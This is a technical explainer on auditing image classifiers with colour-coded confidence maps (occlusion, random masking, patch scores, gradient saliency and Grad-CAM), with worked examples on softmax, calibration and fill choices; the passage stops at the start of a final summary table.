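# Using colour-coded confidence maps to audit image classifiers

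## What a classifier's confidence is and what an audit asks of it

A confidence map uses colour to show an image classifier's confidence in a label when part of the image is hidden or when the classifier receives only a single patch. Auditors use these maps to find classifiers that depend on the wrong part of an image, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs. They also compare average confidence between groups of images to check for unequal treatment. Both uses rely on the confidence number, so this section explains it first.

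### From an image to a confidence

An image classifier is a model that gives an image a score for each label, or class, in a fixed list. Stanford's computer vision course (2025) describes the task as choosing from a predetermined list, such as dog, cat, truck and plane. A classifier with that list cannot answer "bicycle".

A classifier receives an image as a row of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Lecture slides by Dhruv Batra illustrate the simplest kind of classifier with a four-pixel image. For each class, the classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. Pixel values of 56, 231, 24 and 2 give a score of −96.8 for cat and 437.9 for dog. A modern network performs many layers of arithmetic before this step, but it also ends with one raw number per class,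 called a class score or logit. Logits have no natural unit, so a score of 437.9 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of the other classes.

The softmax function turns the scores into values between 0 and 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. For a class k among K classes with scores z:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

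If a classifier gives an image scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, raising e to each score gives about 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each of these by their sum, about 23.80, gives the model's confidences of about 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for ship.

The confidence values depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 13, 11 and 10 would have given the same result. The values also always add up to 1 over the listed classes, so even for a picture of a bicycle, all of the confidence would be split between cat, dog and ship.

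Some classifiers instead use the sigmoid function, which converts each score separately. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50. Developers choose it for yes-or-no questions and for images that can have several labels, such as a chest X-ray that shows more than one disease. The same scores give quite different confidences under the two functions, so an auditor needs to know which one the developer used.

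### Why 0.84 is not an 84% chance

Softmax values look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to 1, but the formula does not ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a test for whether they can be read as probabilities, which is that 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy in this way at every level of confidence.

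Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this gap to training, but don't claim to have proven the cause. Training pushes a network to put more confidence on the correct label, even after it classifies nearly every training image correctly. The easiest way to do that is to push the scores further apart. Doubling the scores 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in "cat" from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the answer.

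Classifiers are not always overconfident, however. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web, and found them underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidences implied. On four sets of medical images the pattern changed again, and the type of architecture mattered more than its generation. So an auditor cannot assume that a classifier's confidence is too high or too low, and has to compare confidence with accuracy on the kind of image the system will be used on.

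People still use softmax confidence partly because they lack an alternative. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as the only measure of uncertainty available in most neural networks at the time.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, can give a percentage when asked, and that figure might be confused with a classifier's confidence. The model generates the percentage as text, whereas a classifier computes its confidence as one label's share of a total divided among a fixed list of labels. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which these models wrote figures near 100% for objects that were not in the picture, and describes their calibration as much less studied than that of classifiers.

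### Three confidences for one image

Suppose the picture with scores 3, 1 and 0 actually shows a dog. The confidence of the top class, the one the classifier picks, is 0.84, and the confidence of the true class is 0.11. An auditor studying how the system treats ships would write down 0.04. All three figures are correct, so if a report gives "the confidence" without naming the class, the reader has to guess which one it means.

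Most products return top-class confidence, which is limited as a warning of error. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, point out that it is by definition the largest of the class confidences, so it tends to be high for wrong answers too. In their test with a small network on ten classes of photographs, the top-class confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped considerably. The confidence given to the correct class separated the two much better.

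True-class confidence above 1/2 guarantees that the answer is right, because the other classes share less than 1/2. Below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong, because some other class must have more than 1/K. Between those limits, the answer can be right or wrong. For example, with three classes, a true class at 0.40 wins against 0.35 and 0.25 but loses against 0.45 and 0.15. An auditor can read true-class confidence from labelled test images, but a system in daily use has no labels, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the value.

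To make a confidence map, the auditor needs the confidence of one fixed class, chosen beforehand and kept even if another class wins. Suppose a classifier gives an image of an animal scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, and covering the animal's head changes them to 0.5, 3 and 0. The confidence in "cat" drops from 0.84 to 0.07, but the top-class confidence rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.88, because the top class is now dog. A map of top-class confidence would therefore show almost nothing at the head. The auditor usually fixes the class that won on the unaltered image and measures every change from its confidence on that image, the starting confidence. In a medical audit, it may make more sense to fix "pneumonia" for every X-ray, including healthy ones.

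### Three questions for an audit

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific requirements. Confidence is only a small part of what an auditor could examine. Still, it bears on three separate questions:

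- How sure is the model on this image?
- For which groups of images is it more or less sure?
- Which parts of the image does its confidence depend on?

A classifier assigns a confidence score to its prediction for each image, and a reliability diagram shows how far to trust those scores. To draw one, the auditor sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin. A calibrated classifier produces a diagonal line. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from a handful of images.

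To answer the question about groups, an auditor needs a table listing each group's average confidence beside its accuracy, or a reliability diagram for each group.

Neither of these relates to places in the image, so the auditor makes an occlusion map by covering one region after another and recording the confidence each time. The Alan Turing Institute's *Occlusion Sensitivity* gives the example of a classifier for crop diseases. Confidence should fall when a patch covers the spots on a leaf. If it falls when the patch covers soil or irrigation equipment, the classifier is using something other than the disease.

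A classifier can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose a photo agency's watermark appears on most of the horse pictures in a collection, and a classifier has come to rely on it. The watermark is then a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but that the classifier is not meant to use. If the test images come from the same collection, the classifier may be right 95% of the time at a confidence of 0.95, in every group the auditor thinks to check. The reliability diagram and the group table will show no problem, and the auditor will find it only by covering the watermark. Conversely, a classifier can be wrong about horses a third of the time even when its map puts all the weight on the horse.

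### What access each question needs

Auditors cannot always see a classifier's confidence. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that labelled photographed faces female or male. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's and Face++'s products returned only a label, so the auditors could count errors but not compare confidences. IBM's also returned a confidence, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned faces but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women.

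What an auditor can do therefore depends on what the system returns.

| What the auditor gets | How sure on this image | Which groups | Which parts of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label only | No answer | Error rates, no confidences | Only places where hiding something changes the label |
| Top label with a rounded confidence | Top class only | Top-class averages | A coarse map, with gaps wherever another label wins |
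| Confidences or scores for every class | Any class | Any class | An occlusion map for any class |
| The network's internals as well | Any class | Any class | Also maps from gradients and activations |

Rounding can hide large changes in a classifier's scores. In a two-class system, a lead of 8 points between the scores gives a confidence of 0.9997, and a lead of 6 gives 0.9975. A service that rounds to two decimals reports 1.00 for both, so an auditor could cover a region of the image that accounts for a quarter of the lead and see no change. Unrounded softmax confidences for every class avoid this problem, because the logarithm of the ratio between two confidences equals the difference between their scores.

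An occlusion map also takes many queries. Covering a 224-pixel-square image with 16-pixel squares laid edge to edge takes 196, which matters if the vendor charges for each query or limits their number. Some of what the auditor needs does not come from the model. Accuracy requires true labels, and a group table requires a record of which group each image belongs to, but an occlusion map for a fixed class requires neither.

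Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access an auditor may have. With black-box access, the auditor can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights, the activations (the values inside the network as it processes an image) and the gradients (how much the output would shift with a small change in each input). Grey-box access lies between the two, and outside-the-box access covers documents, code and training data. These labels are rather coarse for auditing confidence maps, since "black-box" covers both a service that returns only a label and one that returns a thousand unrounded confidences. An audit report is more useful if it states exactly what the classifier returned.

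Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and sees an advantage in the fact that the results necessarily reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that black-box access is not enough. Without access to a system's internals, an auditor can trace a decision to parts of the input only by changing the input and watching the output, and they say the techniques that do this are often misleading.

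Black-box access seems sufficient for questions about single images and groups, provided that the confidences come with the labels and the photographs resemble those in use. The case for it is weaker with occlusion maps, because they record the system's real output on images it would not meet in practice, such as a photograph with a grey square over the middle. Access to the model's internals does not resolve this problem, though it allows other kinds of map to be compared with the first. If a map does reveal a watermark, tracing its origin means examining the training data, which requires outside-the-box access.

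All of these pictures are heat maps, a term for any colour-coded picture laid beside or over an image. Two heat maps that look alike can encode different numbers. Amazon's *Explainability report*, a documentation page for SageMaker Autopilot, describes one in which red marks the regions that matter more for the predicted label and blue those that matter less. The confidence is a separate entry in the same report. In an occlusion map that uses red for high confidence and blue for low, the region that matters most is blue, because confidence is lowest when that region is covered.

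## How confidence maps and other heat maps are made

Several choices can change an occlusion map, such as how much of the image to hide at a time and what to put in its place. An auditor may also receive heat maps made using random masks, single patches or the network's internals.

### The occlusion procedure

1. Fix the class for the whole map. Run the classifier on the unaltered image and write down the starting confidence.
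2. Cover a square patch in the top left corner with a fill, such as plain grey.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the confidence for that position.
4. Restore the original pixels, move the patch sideways by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and run the classifier again. Continue row by row until the patch has crossed the whole image.
5. If the stride is smaller than the patch, most pixels lie under several patch positions. Give each pixel the average of the confidences from all the positions that covered it.
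6. For a confidence-drop map, subtract each of these averages from the starting confidence.

In symbols, let $f_c(x)$ be the confidence in class $c$ for the image $x$, let $x_p$ be the image with the patch at position $p$ covered, and let $P_{ij}$ be the set of positions that cover the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The occlusion map $O$ and the confidence-drop map $D$ are then:

$$O_{ij} = \frac{1}{|P_{ij}|}\sum_{p \in P_{ij}} f_c(x_p), \qquad D_{ij} = f_c(x) - O_{ij}$$

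For example, a patch two cells wide that moves one cell at a time fits in three positions on a strip of four cells. If the confidences at those positions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the first cell gets 0.9, because the patch covers it only once. The second gets the average of 0.9 and 0.4, which is 0.65, the third gets 0.5 and the fourth gets 0.6. The lowest confidence, 0.4, does not appear in the finished strip, because averaging smooths a map and makes its extremes milder.

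Software packages use different names for the result. MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion*, a worked example for Deep Learning Toolbox, describes a function that returns the change in the class's confidence. The output is therefore a confidence-drop map, but the page calls it an "occlusion map".

### Where the method comes from

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier finds the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They moved a grey square over three test photographs and plotted the classifier's confidence in the correct class for each position of the square. The confidence in "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. They concluded that the network was locating the objects, though three photographs are weak evidence for a network with 1,000 classes.

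The other two photographs show that a part of an image can produce strong activity inside a network without having much effect on its answer. Zeiler and Fergus also looked at which part of each image most strongly excited the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing that still keeps track of position. In a photograph of a car, the text on the car excited this layer most, but the confidence depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of a dog with people, the people's faces excited it most, but the confidence depended on the dog.

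A second map shows the most probable label at each position of the square. For most positions this was "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball in the picture, the label became "tennis ball". The confidence map shows only how much the confidence in "pomeranian" fell, not which class gained.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a confidence of 0.92 for "dog". The dog is in the centre, and the camera has printed the date in the bottom right corner. The auditor divides the photograph into four rows of four cells and covers one cell at a time. The patches don't overlap, so there is nothing to average. These are the confidences in "dog" with each cell hidden:

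| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Row 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Row 3 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Row 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Subtracting each value from 0.92 gives the confidence-drop map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Row 2 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
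| Row 3 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Row 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Hiding one of the cells on the dog causes the largest drop in confidence, 0.57. Hiding the date stamp causes the next largest, 0.37, more than hiding any of the other three cells that contain the dog. Hiding the top left cell raises the confidence slightly, so its drop is negative.

The 16 drops add up to 1.58, more than the classifier's original confidence of 0.92, so a drop is not a cell's share of the confidence. Each run hides one cell and leaves the other 15 visible. If the classifier needs two cells together, hiding either one lowers the confidence, and the same loss appears in the map twice.

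### Patch size, stride and shape

For an image $W$ pixels wide, a patch of width $w$ and a stride of $s$, the patch fits in $(W - w)/s + 1$ positions along each side. A 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch and a 16-pixel stride has 13 positions along each side, so the map takes 13 × 13 = 169 runs of the classifier, plus one for the starting confidence. Halving the stride to 8 raises the 169 to 625, and moving the patch one pixel at a time raises it to 37,249.

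A smaller stride gives a finer map but takes more computation. Patch size is harder to choose because small and large patches both have drawbacks. MathWorks notes that small patches bring out small details but make the map noisier. They can also miss an object altogether, because a classifier can still recognise a dog from the rest of its body when a patch covers one ear. A large patch produces a clear drop in confidence, but it covers the object and its surroundings together, so the auditor learns less about where the evidence is. A sensible rule is to make the patch about as large as the feature the auditor suspects, such as a stamp or a lesion, and to repeat the map at a second size.

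In a MathWorks example, GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014, receives a photograph of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel, and gives "miniature poodle" 0.23, "toy poodle" 0.17 and "Tibetan terrier" 0.11. Finer maps for the three classes, made with a 15-pixel patch and a 10-pixel stride, connect the dog's back with both kinds of poodle and its mouth and ears with the terrier. This suggests that a picture showing more of the face would be classified as a Tibetan terrier, and a second photograph of Laika is, at 0.57. One photograph is a weak test, but the map did lead to a prediction that could have been wrong. Because the confidence for "miniature poodle" starts at 0.23, no drop on that map can be larger than 0.23.

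*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) hides whatever part of the image shows a chosen concept, such as "smiling", instead of a square. It uses SigLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a common space, to compare each small patch of the image with the words for the concept. It then hides the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, about 7% of the image, and records the fall in confidence. The result is one number per concept, which is easier to interpret than a grid of squares. But the number depends on SigLIP finding the right region, so an auditor should look at the hidden patches before relying on it.

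Covering one region at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows two dogs, the classifier can remain confident when either one is covered, so an occlusion map may show no drop in confidence anywhere.

### What to put in place of the hidden part

Most classifiers need a value for every pixel, so an auditor who hides part of an image must fill it with something. The traditional grey fill is easy to compute and removes everything underneath, but it also adds a flat square with four sharp edges. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) warn that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are very sensitive to edges. In experiments with their own software, the colour of the box changed which regions seemed important. The software therefore lets the user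 choose the colour or fill the box with random pixel values, which are less likely to look like a new object.

A photograph with a grey square in it may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The classifier's answer may then depend more on the square than on what the square hides. In *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, Thoma (2017) notes an odd result in the figure from Zeiler and Fergus, where covering part of the photograph of an Afghan hound changes the label to "ice lolly", but says only that it needs further investigation. The grey square may have caused the change, but so may something else in the picture that the square left visible, as with the tennis ball.

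Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem on many images. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. With half of each image black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Scattered black squares look somewhat like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the mask. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were mostly unrelated to the original label, and the predicted labels changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first.

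This matters most for methods that hide a lot of the image at once, such as LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the top regions for different colours matched only slightly better than randomly chosen regions would. Occlusion maps are less affected, since a 32-pixel patch covers only about 2% of a 224-pixel image, but Jain and colleagues also show cases where masking a small part of the image was enough to produce the wrong label.

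Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the effect. Vision transformers, which split an image into small squares called tokens and process them as a set, can run with some tokens left out, so no fill is needed. The transformer they tested kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing. Leaving out tokens requires control of the network's computation, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot do it. The other way is to retrain the classifier on images with half their squares missing. This made the ResNet much steadier, but it means the auditor is examining a different classifier from the one in use.

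Blurring the hidden region, instead of filling it with a flat colour, avoids sharp edges and keeps the colours plausible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) note in *RISE* that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on an otherwise plain canvas for a balloon, and that a blurred background makes this less likely. They add that if the blurred region is small, a good classifier can often work out the missing details from the surroundings and from what the blur leaves behind, so the blur removes very little information.

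*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows how much a classifier's confidence can depend on what fills the area outside a mask. Its method searches for a mask that preserves a network's output when a blurred copy of the image fills that area. For one image, the confidence in "spaniel" was 0.93 with the blurred copy outside the mask and 0.34 with grey there instead. For a coucal, a kind of bird, the two figures were 1.00 and 0.26. The pixels inside the mask were the same each time, so a person who saw only the mask could not tell whether they were enough for the classifier.

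The fill used to replace removed pixels can also change which heat map appears best. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied classifiers that sort maps of defects on silicon wafers. They removed pixels in the order of importance given by each classifier's heat map and averaged the confidence along the way, so a lower figure means a better map. When they set the removed pixels to zero, a vision transformer with a map made from its attention values came first at 0.22, and a ResNet with a Grad-CAM map scored 0.49. When they used blur instead, the ResNet came first at 0.56, and the transformer scored 0.69. Zero is the background value in a wafer map, so it erases a defect, whereas a blur may leave enough of a compact defect for the classifier to recognise. This comparison used 198 images and one trained copy of each model,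 so the exact figures matter less than the change of order.

Another option is inpainting, where a generative model fills the gap with something plausible. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because plain masking makes unrealistic pictures, and cites medical studies that replaced lesions with healthy-looking tissue. If the gap follows the object's outline too closely, a rim of the object can remain, and the generative model may then fail to fill the gap with background. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) therefore widens the gap by a few pixels on every side. In its example photograph of rose hips, the classifier's confidence dropped significantly with the wider gap.

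Behind all these options is the question of what it means for part of an image to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the parts of an input, distinguish three definitions. Let $v$ be the visible pixels and $h$ the pixels that replace the hidden ones:

- $f_c(v, r)$ is the output with one fixed fill $r$, such as grey.
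- $\mathbb{E}_{h}[f_c(v, h)]$ is the average over many fills chosen without regard to $v$, such as the same region of other photographs.
- $\mathbb{E}[f_c(v, h) \mid v]$ is the average over fills that would plausibly occur together with $v$.

The two averages agree if the hidden and visible pixels vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph do not. Inpainting is an attempt at the last definition, which has a serious weakness in an audit even though it sounds the most natural. If every dog photograph in a collection has a date stamp in the corner, a generative model trained on that collection could fill the hidden corner with another date stamp, because that is the most plausible content given a dog in the centre. The confidence would stay at 0.92, and the auditor would miss the shortcut that a plain grey square would have revealed.

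Tokas and colleagues choose the fill automatically. They try seven, including blur, black, white and the average colour, and keep the one that shifts SigLIP's image vector in the direction closest to that of the concept's text vector. This tailors the fill to the image, but makes drops harder to compare between images with different fills.

No fill is neutral, so an auditor should state which one was used and remake the map with a second, dissimilar one. If covering a region lowers the classifier's confidence whether the fill is grey, blur or pixels from another photograph, the fill is unlikely to be the cause.

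### Confidence or class score

An auditor can map the confidence or the scores behind it, and the two can give different pictures. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin $m$, which is how far one class score is ahead of the other:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose hiding a region lowers the margin by 4 points. If the margin falls from 8 to 4, the confidence goes from 0.9997 to 0.982, a drop of 0.018. If it falls from 2 to −2, the confidence goes from 0.88 to 0.12, a drop of 0.76. Hiding the region removes the same amount of evidence in both cases, but the second drop in confidence is about 43 times as large. Confidence changes little near 0 and 1, an effect called saturation, so a map for a very confident classifier can look blank even if the classifier relies heavily on one region.

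With more than two classes, the log-odds do the work of the margin. They are the score of the chosen class minus a combined score for all the others, and an auditor can calculate them from the confidence alone:

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

In the dog example, the starting confidence of 0.92 corresponds to log-odds of 2.44. Hiding the cell in row 2, column 2 lowers the log-odds by 3.06, and hiding the date stamp lowers them by 2.24. The cells stay in the same order as with confidences, but the small effects look larger. Hiding the top left cell raises the log-odds by 0.50 and the confidence by 0.03, while hiding the dog cell in row 3, column 3 lowers the log-odds by 0.71 and the confidence by 0.07. A confidence rounded to 1.00 would have infinite log-odds.

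A map of the raw score for one class avoids saturation but can miss the effect of changes in the other classes' scores. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, and hiding a region raises the score for dog to 4 without affecting the other two. The map of the raw cat score is blank at that region, even though the confidence in "cat" has fallen from 0.84 to 0.27.

The choice between confidence and log-odds depends on the purpose of the audit. If a system acts on confidences above a threshold, its decisions change only if the confidence changes, so confidence is the right quantity for finding out how a region could affect them. Log-odds are better for finding out whether the classifier uses a region at all, particularly if the starting confidence is above 0.99.

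### Random masking

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, hides about half of the image at a time in a random pattern and repeats this thousands of times. To make each mask, they take a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep or drop each cell with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and cut out a piece of the right size at a random offset, so that the cells don't always fall in the same places. Multiplying the image by the mask keeps some regions and darkens others to zero. If $M_n$ is mask number $n$ of $N$, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, the map is:

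$$S_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i,j)$$

Here $x \odot M_n$ is the image multiplied by the mask, pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the value at a pixel more simply, as the average prediction over all the masks that leave that pixel visible, ignoring the masks' soft edges. So a high value in a RISE map means that the classifier tends to be confident when that place is visible, whereas a high value in an occlusion map means that it stays confident when that place is covered.

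Random masks can reveal evidence that covering a single patch misses. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and some background, and the confidence in "dog" is 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either dog alone leaves the confidence at 0.9, so an occlusion map shows no drop at either dog. With random masks, a region's score is the average confidence over the masks that show it. There are eight ways to show or hide the three regions. The four that show the left dog all give 0.9, so the left dog scores 0.9, and so does the right dog. Of the four that show the background, three give 0.9 and one gives 0.1, so the background scores 0.7.

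Both dogs now stand out. The background has no effect on the classifier, but its value is 0.7, not 0, because 0.7 is the average confidence over all the masks and a region that makes no difference always ends up near that average. Readers therefore need to know the average to interpret the values of a RISE map.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the method to explain why a ResNet-50 wrongly detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training images.

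The random-mask method takes a lot of computation. The study used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for ResNet-50, while its sliding patch, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, took 441 runs. Because the masks are random, some noise remains even after thousands of runs, especially if the objects in the picture differ in size. The masks also hide about half of the image, well beyond the point at which the ResNet-50 tested by Jain and colleagues began to give unrelated labels. Averaging over many masks removes some of that effect, but it cannot remove a bias that all the masks share.

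### Patch-score maps

A patch-score map reverses the occlusion test. The auditor cuts out one patch, enlarges it to the size the classifier expects and records the confidence for that patch alone. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe an earlier version by Oquab and colleagues, who classified many patches around each pixel and gave the pixel the average of their scores. If $Q_{ij}$ is the set of patches that contain the pixel and $x|_q$ is patch $q$ on its own:

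$$T_{ij} = \frac{1}{|Q_{ij}|} \sum_{q \in Q_{ij}} f_c(x|_q)$$

An occlusion map shows whether the classifier needs a region, while a patch-score map shows whether the region is enough by itself. The two maps can disagree and both be correct. A wheel on its own may be enough for a confident "car" classification, but hiding that wheel in the full photograph barely lowers the classifier's confidence because the rest of the car is still visible. Conversely, a dog's nose may be weak evidence by itself but decide between two breeds when the whole face is visible.

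Patch-score maps also require the classifier to score unfamiliar images. A 32-pixel patch must be enlarged sevenfold in each direction to fill a 224-pixel input, and few classifiers are trained on such magnified fragments. Softmax splits all of the confidence among the listed classes, so a patch of plain lawn may receive a fairly high confidence for "sheep" only because the other classes fit it even less.

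### Gradient saliency

The remaining maps need access to the network's internals. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to rank pixels by their influence on a class score. They start from the simplest classifier, a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of a weight tells how much its pixel can influence the score. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $x_0$ it behaves approximately like one:

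$$S_c(x) \approx w^{\top} x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the class score before softmax, $w$ contains one gradient for each pixel value and $b$ is a constant. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one for each of red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three after removing the signs:

$$G_{ij} = \max_{k}\, |w_{ijk}|$$

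A pixel's value on the map is the largest of its three gradients, ignoring sign, so gradients of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 give a value of 0.05. The network can compute all the gradients in a single backward pass, which runs the calculation in reverse from the score to the pixels. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" averages ten such maps for each image, made from ten cropped and mirrored copies, because its classifier also processed images that way.

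Because the gradient's sign is removed, a change at a bright point could either raise or lower the score. The map also shows the effect of tiny changes, whereas an occlusion map shows the effect of removing a whole region. If a network's response to a feature has levelled off, a slight change to the feature has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the feature might lower the score a great deal.

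Taking the gradient of the class score instead of the confidence avoids a second kind of levelling off. In the two-class case, the gradient of the confidence is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the margin. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but about 0.0003 at a margin of 8, so the gradient of the confidence almost disappears when the confidence is close to 1. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores for a different reason in a related experiment, where they generated an image to strongly represent a class. An optimiser can raise the confidence in a class by lowering the scores of the other classes, so the image may not look much like the class.

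### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map that marks regions and not individual pixels, and that differs clearly from one class to another. Their method, Grad-CAM, uses the last convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of many channels, each of which is a small grid of activations that records how strongly a certain pattern is present at each place. For channel $k$ with activations $A^k_{ij}$, the method averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ places in the grid, which gives the channel a single weight:

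$$\beta_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \beta_k A^k\Big)$$

As an example, take a layer with only two channels and a grid of two by two places:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

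Suppose the gradients of the "dog" score are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first channel and −0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2 for the second. Their averages, 0.5 and −0.2, are the weights. The first channel counts in favour of "dog" and the second against it. The weighted sum and the finished map are:

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

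The bottom left place had no activity, and the bottom right place counted against "dog". In the finished map both are zero and have the same colour. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because these probably belong to other classes and the maps located objects less well with them. An auditor looking for evidence against a class needs the map from before this step. If every total is negative or zero, the map is blank. Jia and colleagues found blank Grad-CAM maps for wafers without a defect.

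The value 2.0 is not a confidence and has no fixed scale. However, if a network averages each channel over the grid and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages, the sum of the map before ReLU is proportional to the score, apart from any added constant. Grad-CAM then gives the same result as an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). For other networks, Grad-CAM's weights are an approximation.

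The grid is coarse. In VGG, a network that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, it has 14 by 14 places, so each place covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. GoogLeNet has 7 by 7, and one of the wafer classifiers, with images of 64 by 64 pixels, had only 2 by 2. The software smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which produces rounded shapes. Because their outlines come from the enlargement, an auditor should not expect them to follow the edge of an object or to separate a small stamp from what lies next to it. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps made from earlier layers distinguish less well between classes.

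Grad-CAM is popular partly because it is fast, needing only one run of the classifier and part of a backward pass for each map. MathWorks reports that it usually gives similar results to occlusion. Where the two differ, the occlusion map records changes in the classifier's output that the auditor has observed, though these depend on the fill used to cover parts of the image. The Grad-CAM map is calculated from values inside the network, so its faithfulness to the output has to be tested.

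### What the colour stands for

The run counts in this table are for one 224-pixel image. The sign and the colour scale vary from one tool to another.

| Map | What the colour at a place stands for | What the auditor needs | Runs of the classifier |
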